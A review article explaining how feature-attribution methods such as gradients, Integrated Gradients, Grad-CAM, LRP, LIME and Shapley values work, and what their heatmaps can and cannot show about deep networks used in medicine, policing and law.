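# Feature attribution for deep networks in medicine, policing and law: what it shows and who can use it

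## What a feature attribution is meant to establish

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. For one input and one output, such a method computes a score for each part of the input, such as a pixel of an image, a word of a text or a laboratory value in a patient's record. The score estimates how much that part contributed to the output. When the input is an image, software usually draws the scores over it in colour, and the result is called a heatmap or saliency map. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022), describes the problem that these methods address in legislation, law enforcement and healthcare. People in these fields need to find out what in an input drives a network's decisions, so that they can make sure it is appropriate to the context.

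*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and produces a probability of pneumonia, with a heatmap of the areas most indicative of the disease. The researchers compared it with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as a reader catches more cases and raises fewer false alarms. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

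That comparison measures how often the network agrees with expert readers. It does not show whether the output depended on the lungs at all. A chest film also shows tubes, wires and the marks that technicians place on it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that networks can tell almost perfectly which hospital system a film came from. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not a proper basis for the decision.

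Reading the network's calculations does not settle the matter. A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input features, here the brightness of each pixel, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the results on. Each later layer does much the same with the results it receives, and the last one produces the probability. CheXNet has 121 layers. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs come close to the labels on a large set of examples. CheXNet was trained on nearly 100,000 films, whose labels came from software that processed radiologists' reports.

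A deep network is a black box in the sense that anyone with the file can read every weight, but reading them doesn't explain what the network does. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, attribute this to the network's internal state, whose millions of interdependent values may be too complex for a person to comprehend. They distinguish transparency, which concerns how a model works inside, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns how it behaved. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure that someone applies after training to a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Medical heatmaps are post-hoc explanations (*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*). The alternative is an interpretable model, whose workings a person can read and check.

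### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the heatmap for the pneumonia patient is red over the lower left lung, and the radiologist sees a shadow there too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The radiologist's agreement makes the map plausible, which is easy to mistake for evidence that it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

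An experiment on written explanations shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading models that received the images and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were in some cases indistinguishable from the reference ones. Where they cite something visible on the X-ray, they cannot be faithful, because the model never received one. Nothing in the explanations showed that the image was missing. Heatmaps are a different kind of explanation, but their readers face the same problem of judging faithfulness from the explanation alone.

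An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) describes a breast-cancer classifier that had learned to recognise the scanner's resolution and predicted cancer from high-resolution images very accurately. "This image has a high resolution" would be a faithful explanation of its output, but no oncologist would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis. It is also the explanation the hospital most needs to see. If developers choose a method because its explanations please doctors, it will tend to hide such cases.

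Clinical papers nevertheless often report plausibility. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, noting visible attention to artefacts in 9%. The score measures how well the maps matched what clinicians expected to see. The maps came only from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, where a match is most likely.

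A low score would be just as hard to interpret. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians studied heatmaps for a network that inferred a patient's sex from a heart trace, and found no clinically meaningful waveform that it consistently reacted to. But doctors do not know how to infer sex from a heart trace, so the maps may have misrepresented the network, or the network may have used something that doctors have not learned to see.

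Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject users' performance as a test. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights show nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

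They want a graded measure of faithfulness, though, rather than perfection, because an explanation loses something when it simplifies, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it goes wrong. Under a graded measure, a method could count as faithful enough for one model, one task or one range of inputs.

### Three senses of "appropriate"

A faithful heatmap shows which part of the input the model used, but not whether the content of that part is a legitimate basis for the decision. The literature is imprecise about this distinction. For example, *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* says explanation methods should ensure that models did not operate on "unrelated features", but that phrase doesn't specify how a feature must be related.

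Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Of these, 44% called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because it is harmful, and 18% because a human would not use it. Many gave more than one reason. Only 12 papers used the standard statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

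For decisions about patients, suspects and defendants, a feature can be appropriate to the context in three senses:

- **Stable:** it keeps its predictive value elsewhere, at other hospitals, in later years and for other groups of people.
- **Relevant:** it has a clinical or causal connection with the thing that the model predicts.
- **Permitted:** the law allows a decision of this kind to rest on it.

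This list omits likeness to human reasoning, which is closer to plausibility. Requiring it would exclude any real sign of disease that doctors have yet to discover.

In practice, a feature can be relevant in one sense but not in another. In medicine the clearest example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public reproduction of CheXNet and found that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive film above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain should predict a collapsed lung in any hospital that treats the condition this way, so it is a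 fairly stable feature. It is not relevant in the causal sense, because it is a consequence of the diagnosis, and it is absent in the untreated patients whose lives are at risk. The treated patients in these data were still a concern in 2026, when *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* cited them as a reason for repeating its main result on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

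The location a heatmap highlights may also reveal little about what the model detected. Rajpurkar and colleagues printed a heatmap for a patient with a collapsed right lung and a chest drain, and wrote in the caption that the model detected "the abnormal lung". But a drain normally sits on the same side of the chest as the lung it treats, so a coloured patch on that side could mean that the model detected either the lung or the drain.

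In policing, facial features are relevant but not stable. When a force uses a network to match a face from a video with a photograph, the match should rest on these features. But Ras and colleagues cite studies in which face recognition was significantly less accurate for people who are not white or not male, and they criticise federal law enforcement agencies for using it anyway. A heatmap centred on the eyes and nose could look equally appropriate for a true match and a false one.

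In law, the difficulty is that a feature can be a stable predictor and still be unlawful to use. Even if ethnicity improved forecasts of reoffending in every court district, a judge in Britain or the United States could not lawfully base a sentence on it. Leaving ethnicity out of the input does not solve the problem. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, warn that making a model blind to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can increase it. A postcode may carry much of the same information as ethnicity, so a high attribution score for the postcode does not settle whether a judge may lawfully use the forecast.

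### From scores to a safeguard

The case for attribution as a safeguard is an inference in three steps:

1. The scores show what the model used for this output.
2. What the model used is an appropriate ground for this kind of decision.
3. The person who receives the explanation can act on it.

Step 1 is a claim about faithfulness. Evidence for or against it can come from mathematical proofs of what a method's scores must or cannot show, from tests on networks where researchers built in the basis for the decision and so know the right answer, and from experiments that erase the highest-scoring parts of an input to see whether the output changes. Clinicians' approval of an attribution is not evidence either way.

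Evidence for step 2 has to come from outside the network, such as results at other hospitals, medical knowledge of cause and effect, or statutes and case law. McDermid and colleagues point out that attributions describe a decision but do not justify it. A feature has a large weight because it helped to produce accurate outputs in training, and only the people who built and chose the model can explain why that should count as a good reason. Attributions are also better at discrediting a decision than at supporting one. If a faithful heatmap puts most of the weight on a hospital's mark, that is enough to discredit the decision, but if it puts the weight on the lung, the network may have relied on either the disease or the drain.

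Step 3 concerns people and institutions. The relevant evidence includes experiments in which doctors or other users make decisions with and without explanations, and surveys of what users want. Legal texts also matter, because an explanation is of little use to someone with no power to change the outcome. This step can fail even when the other two hold. For example, a doctor may receive a map that accurately shows what the model relied on, but not recognise that it was an improper basis for the decision.

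### Three audiences

McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups with a stake in such explanations, including insurers and accident investigators. Most of the burden falls on the regulator, the practitioner and the affected person. Their tasks differ enough that one heatmap is unlikely to serve all three.

A regulator who approves a system before use or audits it afterwards needs to know about the model as a whole, but an attribution covers only one input. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that explanations of single decisions are no evidence that a model is trustworthy overall, and collecting many of them helps only in part. McDermid and colleagues used attributions to compare two networks they had trained to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The attribution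 method gave age, gender and ethnicity scores near zero in the first network, but gave age and gender more weight in the second. The researchers decline to call the first network less biased, but they argue that the scores let a regulator ask the right questions, ones that accuracy alone would not have prompted. That claim is reasonable for an audit tool, although it assumes step 1 for both networks.

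The practitioner (a doctor, a police officer, a judge or a lawyer) has one case and often little time, and must accept the network's output or override it. Ras and colleagues ask how a person who is accountable for a decision can trust a network's recommendation and justify using it. They answer that trust needs a rationale that is easy to interpret, relatable, connected with context or past experience, and in line with the user's own thinking. All four qualities describe how well an explanation suits its reader, and a plausible but unfaithful heatmap could have them all. Their guide does discuss fidelity later, in its treatment of how to evaluate explanations. The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* finds explanation methods in wide use, but also reports the objection that they often mislead about individual decisions, which are the ones a practitioner has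 to make. Doctors can judge whether a feature is clinically relevant, but they are poorly placed to know whether it is reliable at other hospitals.

The affected person (a patient, suspect, defendant or applicant) wants to understand the decision and perhaps to contest it. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, this person asks "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently to get a better result next time. Attribution is weak on the second question. In Gilpin and colleagues' scheme, such methods can address why a particular input led to an output, but not how the output could be changed. Their example is a refused loan, where the applicant wants to hear that another $1,000 a month would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Gilpin and colleagues add that people also need recourse, a way to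 change a result they disagree with. Whether the law gives them a right to any explanation is a separate question. A defendant who learns that a score rested on a wrong entry in the record has something definite to dispute, but a patient can do very little with a red patch over a lung without expert help.

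## How attributions are computed

An expert can't explain what a red patch over a patient's lung means without knowing which calculation produced it. Developers can choose from dozens of attribution methods, and two of them may give quite different maps for the same network and X-ray. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these differences to five choices that users rarely see: what counts as the absence of a feature, which reference input the method compares with the actual input, which path it follows from the reference to the actual input, how it alters the input, and which rule it uses to pass credit back through the network.

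In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is one of its d features, and f(x) is the output to be explained, usually the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia. The baseline, x′, is a reference input, such as a black image or an average patient.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same:

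scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at x

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where each pixel has a fixed weight and a larger weight means more influence. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it for images very close to the input image x, and the gradient supplies the weights of that function. The paper scores each pixel by the absolute value of its weight. The score indicates how much a small change to the pixel would change the output, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower it.

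A feature's gradient can be close to zero even when the feature mattered a great deal. This is called saturation, and it happens when a finding has already pushed a risk score so close to its maximum that a slight change in the finding barely changes the score.

Gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and found that the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. The network classified every version correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and take the average:

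SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at x + noise

SmoothGrad measures a network's average sensitivity to each pixel across slightly noisy copies of an image. Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They had no known right answer to compare the maps with, so they chose these settings and judged the method against its rivals by looking at the maps. This gives evidence that the maps look plausible to people, but not that they accurately reflect how the network reaches its output.

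A heatmap's appearance also depends on how the software colours the scores. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps those values, the map may come out almost entirely black.

### Integrated Gradients and the axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by adding up gradients along the whole route from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, uses this formula:

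IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For an X-ray and a black baseline, a program carries it out in four steps:

1. Make a series of blends, from the black image through dim versions of the X-ray to the X-ray itself.
2. Compute the gradient for each blend.
3. Average the gradients for each pixel.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the pixel's value in the X-ray and its value in the baseline.

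Ras and colleagues describe the result as the cumulative sensitivity of the output to a feature. More exactly, it is the feature's share of the change in output as all the features move together, at the same pace, from baseline to input.

These shares add up to the whole change. Let g(α) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the path. The slope of g is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and this integral is also the sum of the scores. This property, called completeness, matters most when people use the output as a quantity, as an insurer does when a model sets a premium. It also provides a way to check the arithmetic, since a sum that falls short of f(x) − f(x′) means the program took too few steps.

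Completeness is one of several axioms, which are properties that researchers think an attribution method ought to have. The main ones are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and their outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output has a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
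- Symmetry: two features that play identical roles in f, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, have equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input have the same scores, however they differ inside.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that linearity is useful for voting systems. If a hospital averages the outputs of five networks, it can average their attributions too. Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms, whereas the plain gradient fails completeness and sensitivity.

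Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. With a black image as the baseline, the scores concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. The scores were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside, so the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundary.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

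Some methods use the values inside the network as well as its input and output. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on convolutional networks. The layers of such a network scan the image with small filters, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, A₁, A₂ and so on, and combines them:

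weightₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid

heatmap = max(0, Σ weightₖ × Aₖ)

A Grad-CAM heatmap shows where the image contains patterns that count towards the class. It leaves out evidence against the class, because the formula sets negative values to zero. It is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The smooth patches of colour in published heatmaps come from stretching this grid over the image. CheXNet's heatmaps came from class activation mapping, an older method that Grad-CAM generalises.

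The averaging can also discard information. If a pattern raises the output in one cell and lowers it equally in another, its weight is zero and it does not appear on the map. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then the next layer, until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, presented it as a way of decomposing a decision into contributions from single pixels. If neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives each neuron i below it a share in proportion to zᵢⱼ, its own value times the weight of the connection:

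Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

For example, if a neuron holds relevance 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, it passes 6 down to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which *What is relevant in a text document?* calls conservation. The final scores can be positive or negative. In the tissue images of *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, red marks pixels in favour of a class and blue marks pixels against it.

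LRP is a family of rules. The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so developers often add a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator. The tissue researchers set ε to 1 in the last layer and used a different rule in the convolutional layers. A large ε breaks exact conservation. In the example above, the rule would pass down only 6.4 of the 8 if ε were 1. An LRP score is therefore the share of the output that a particular set of rules assigns to a feature in a particular network.

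LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance in general. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two networks that have identical outputs but different LRP scores, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accepts their result. Sarpong and Commey, however, treat the axiom as holding for standard rules on some architectures.

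### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

An auditor without access to a vendor's weights can still submit inputs and read the outputs. Occlusion needs nothing more. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position. For a patch p,

scoreₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

One way to score part of an image is to cover it with a grey square, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how far the network's output falls. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". But a grey square only approximates removing that part of the image. On a chest film, healthy lung is dark and pneumonia is lighter, so a grey square over the lung could itself resemble disease.

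LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, removes several parts at once. It makes many copies of the input with random regions or words removed, collects the network's outputs for them, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the results:

choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z lists which parts a copy keeps, x_z is the copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) explains that in practice the user limits the complexity, for instance by fixing the number of features in the linear model. The scores are the coefficients of g, the weights that let a simple model approximate the network near this input.

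LIME and gradient methods are related. Galinkin cites a proof that a version of LIME for continuous data gives, on average, the same explanation as SmoothGrad when both use the same random noise.

Shapley values come from economics, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the joint gains of a group among its members. To apply them here, researchers treat the features as members of the group and define v(S) as the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score is

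φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. An equivalent procedure is to add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average this over every possible order. The score is thus the average difference that the feature makes on arrival. Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every v.

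Twenty features form more than a million sets, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating them. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the program tries every combination of features. In practice the program tries only a sample of combinations, so the coefficients are estimates.

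The formula leaves v undefined, and v can be defined in two main ways. The interventional version fills in absent features from a baseline or from other patients, regardless of the present features. This can create impossible people, such as a pregnant man. The conditional version fills in values that are likely given the present features, which avoids impossible people but spreads credit among correlated features. Suppose a model uses only x₁, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Knowing either one is enough to know the output, so the conditional version gives half the credit to x₂, even though the model ignores it. The interventional version gives x₂ no credit. The two versions could therefore lead a regulator to opposite conclusions about whether a model uses ethnicity, and the term "SHAP value" alone does not specify which version was used.

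### Attention weights and extracted rationales

These methods also work on text, with words or parts of words as the features. A language network converts each word into a list of numbers, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, although it corresponds to no actual word. They applied this to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer needed and found that "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, which is plainly a shortcut.

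Attention weights are an alternative that requires no extra computation, because the network already produces them. Many language networks contain attention layers, in which each word's representation takes in information from the others, and the weights are the proportions in which it does so. However, they describe how information mixes inside one layer rather than how a word affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a word can also influence the result by routes that bypass attention. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions, as well as a reply that attention may still be one plausible explanation among several. A method called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information through the whole network, but it still measures mixing rather than effect.

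Rationale extraction changes the model itself. One network selects passages from the text, and a second makes the decision from those passages alone. A developer trains them together to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of breaks between passages)

so that the selection is short and readable but still sufficient for the decision. Ras and colleagues class such models as intrinsic, because they produce the explanation along with the output. The selected passages answer a question that no attribution score settles, namely which words the deciding network received. They do not explain why the selector chose them. The selector has read the whole document, so its choice can also carry information about the parts it left out.

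The table lists what each method requires in practice. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes the gradients for all features at once.

| Method | Access needed | Baseline or replacement value | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | None | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | None, but a noise level | About 50 gradient computations |
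| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | A complete baseline input | 20 to 300 gradient computations, up to 1,000 for a translation network |
| Grad-CAM | One layer's values and gradients | None | One forward and a partial backward pass |
| LRP | All weights and internal values | None stated, but zero acts as the reference | One forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs only | A fill, such as grey | One forward pass per patch |
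| LIME | Inputs and outputs only | A fill for removed parts | One forward pass per altered copy |
| Exact Shapley values | Inputs and outputs only | A baseline or a set of reference patients | 2ᵈ combinations, each with one or more forward passes |
| KernelSHAP | Inputs and outputs only | As for exact Shapley values | One or more forward passes per sampled combination |
| Attention weights | Internal values | None | No extra computation |
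| Rationale extraction | Control over training | Blanks for unselected words | No extra computation, but a new model to train |

### One prediction, several correct answers

A function of two features is enough to show how far the methods can diverge. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂)

and think of x₁ and x₂ as two clinical findings, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The output is an alarm that cannot rise above 1. Either finding is enough to bring it to the maximum, and the second does so twice as fast. The patient has both, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is min(1, 3) = 1. The baseline is a patient with neither, (0, 0), whose output is 0.

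The **gradient** attribution is (0, 0). At the input, x₁ + 2·x₂ is 3, far above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change in either finding leaves the output at 1. Zero is the correct local sensitivity. SmoothGrad gives nearly the same result because, with noise of 0.15 on each finding, the sum would have to fall about six standard deviations to change the output.

**Occlusion** gives the attributions (0, 0). Setting x₁ to 0 gives f(0, 1) = min(1, 2) = 1, and setting x₂ to 0 gives f(1, 0) = 1. Neither removal lowers the output, because the other finding is sufficient. Removing both lowers the alarm to 0, so the zero attributions do not mean that the findings did not matter.

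**Integrated Gradients: (1/3, 2/3).** The path from baseline to input runs through the points (α, α), where x₁ + 2·x₂ equals 3α. While α is below 1/3 the gradient is (1, 2), and after that it is (0, 0). So

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

IG₂ = (1 − 0) × 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

When the two findings increase together from zero, the second contributes two-thirds of the rise. Approximating the integral with 20 equal steps gives 0.30 and 0.60, which add up to only 0.90. Using 200 steps gives 0.33 and 0.66.

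The **Shapley values** are (1/2, 1/2). If x₁ is switched on first, the output rises from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ is switched on first, the output rises from 0 to f(0, 1) = 1, and x₁ adds nothing. Each finding therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 1/2. The second finding's larger weight doesn't increase its Shapley value, because either finding, when fully switched on, is enough to bring the output to 1.

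LIME's attributions depend on its settings. Suppose LIME evaluates the model on all four combinations of present and absent findings, replaces each absent finding with 0, and applies no complexity penalty. It then gives (1/2, 1/2) if the four combinations are weighted equally, and (1/3, 1/3) if each absent finding halves a combination's weight.

LRP's scores depend on how the network computes f. Here s is x₁ + 2·x₂, and ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero. For findings that are never negative, one network can compute the alarm as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) and another as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), with identical outputs. In the first network, the two neurons have values 3 and 2, so the basic rule gives them relevance 3 and −2. Each passes one-third of its relevance to x₁ and two-thirds to x₂ (leaving the constant term out of the division), so the scores are (1/3, 2/3). In the second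 network, the only neuron has the value 0. With a small ε to avoid dividing by zero, it passes on no relevance, so the scores are (0, 0). Grad-CAM does not apply because neither network has a convolutional layer.

Suppose the baseline is instead (1, 0), a patient who already has the first finding. The output for that patient is also 1, so there is no difference to explain. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of zero because x₁ does not change along the path. x₂ does change, but its score is also zero because the alarm's output stays at its maximum throughout, so the gradient for x₂ is zero. The Shapley values are also (0, 0), because neither finding changes the output in either order. Both methods still satisfy completeness, and only the baseline differs from the previous example.

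### Choosing a baseline in a clinic

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and produces an output close to zero. For photographs they use a black image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies by pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues point out that this gives black pixels a score of zero, so the map of a correctly recognised black ball will never highlight the ball. Chest films have the same problem because air appears dark on them. In a patient with a collapsed lung, the most important sign may be a dark region of air outside the lung, which will have low scores against a black baseline even if the network relies on it heavily. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images, and prefer a blurred copy or an average image.

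For a patient's record, choosing the baseline is a clinical decision. Suppose a risk score rises by 2 points for each unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A patient in intensive care has a level of 3, the ward average is 4, and a healthy person has about 1. Compared with the healthy person, the patient's lactate contributes 2 × (3 − 1) = +4 points. Compared with the average patient on the ward, it contributes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. Both figures are correct, but a doctor would be wrong to find the second reassuring, because the level is abnormal. A doctor can use the healthy baseline to explain why the patient is at risk at all, and the ward average to help decide which patient on the ward should have the next free bed.

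A healthy patient and an average patient are both hard to specify as baselines. A healthy patient has to have some age and sex, and if the baseline is a healthy 30-year-old, age will dominate an 80-year-old's scores. An average patient may resemble no real person, because averaging the records can produce someone who is half male and one-tenth pregnant. A baseline of zeros, in a raw record, describes a person with no pulse and no blood pressure. Many developers rescale each variable so that its average becomes zero, and a default baseline of zeros then represents the average patient, even if nobody intended that. Expected gradients repeats the calculation for many baselines drawn from the training data and averages the results, so it compares the patient with a population, which someone still has to choose.

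The choice of baseline can also hide a model's use of a feature from a regulator. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any feature on which the patient and the baseline agree gets a score of zero. A vendor who compares each patient with a baseline of the same sex and ethnicity will report zero for both, however the model uses them. Shapley values with a single fixed baseline also give matching features a score of zero.

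Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present scores that depend on it as the only correct ones. They propose a ten-item checklist, which is not yet an accepted standard. The first seven items would let someone else reproduce the scores: the model and the exact output explained, the unit of the features and any processing of the display, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the number of steps or samples. The other three concern evidence: checks that the scores depend on what the model learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known ways the method can fail.

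Much of the information about how an attribution was computed fits in a line or two beneath the heatmap. One sample entry specifies Integrated Gradients for the predicted class's score, computed for individual pixels, with a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 200 steps along a straight path.

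## What can be proved about attributions

A full record of the baseline, path and number of steps lets someone else reproduce an attribution, but does not establish what a reader may conclude from the attribution. Proofs can settle part of that question for every model that meets their assumptions, while experiments cover only the networks that researchers trained.

### The case for the axioms

The mathematical case for attribution rests mainly on Shapley's proof that only one way of dividing the total satisfies his axioms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives another version that uses three properties, called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes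 so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features.

A uniqueness theorem can help justify how something is divided. An insurer that uses Shapley values to split a premium among risk factors can tell a customer who objects that any other split would break one of the properties the theorem requires. This justification is limited because the insurer also chose how to treat absent features, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that such choices lead to different Shapley values for the same model.

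A more serious difficulty is that the axioms do not connect a feature's score with the model's output for slightly different inputs. Doctors, auditors and applicants usually want to know how the model would behave if something were different, rather than how to divide a total among features. For example, they may want to know whether the probability of pneumonia would stay high without the hospital's mark, or whether a higher income would have secured the loan.

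Researchers often treat features with scores near zero as if they had no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how practitioners average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard the features with small averages.

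### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such readings have no general justification when a method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take two models:

f(z) = z

g(z) = 2z up to z = 0.75, and 3 − 2z after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. Near the input, however, increasing the feature raises f and lowers g, so an applicant who took the score as advice to increase the feature would do worse under g.

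A score of zero can also mislead. If a model's output rises with slope 2 up to z = 0.5 and then falls with slope 2, it is 0 at both ends, so the feature gets a score of 0. Yet near the input, the output changes twice as fast as the feature does.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It treats the reader of an attribution as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value, and the alternative that it changes by at least 1%. A test is any rule that takes the attribution, and nothing else about the model, and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

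- **Specificity:** the lowest probability of accepting the null hypothesis, among all models for which it is true.
- **Sensitivity:** the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, among all models for which the alternative is true.

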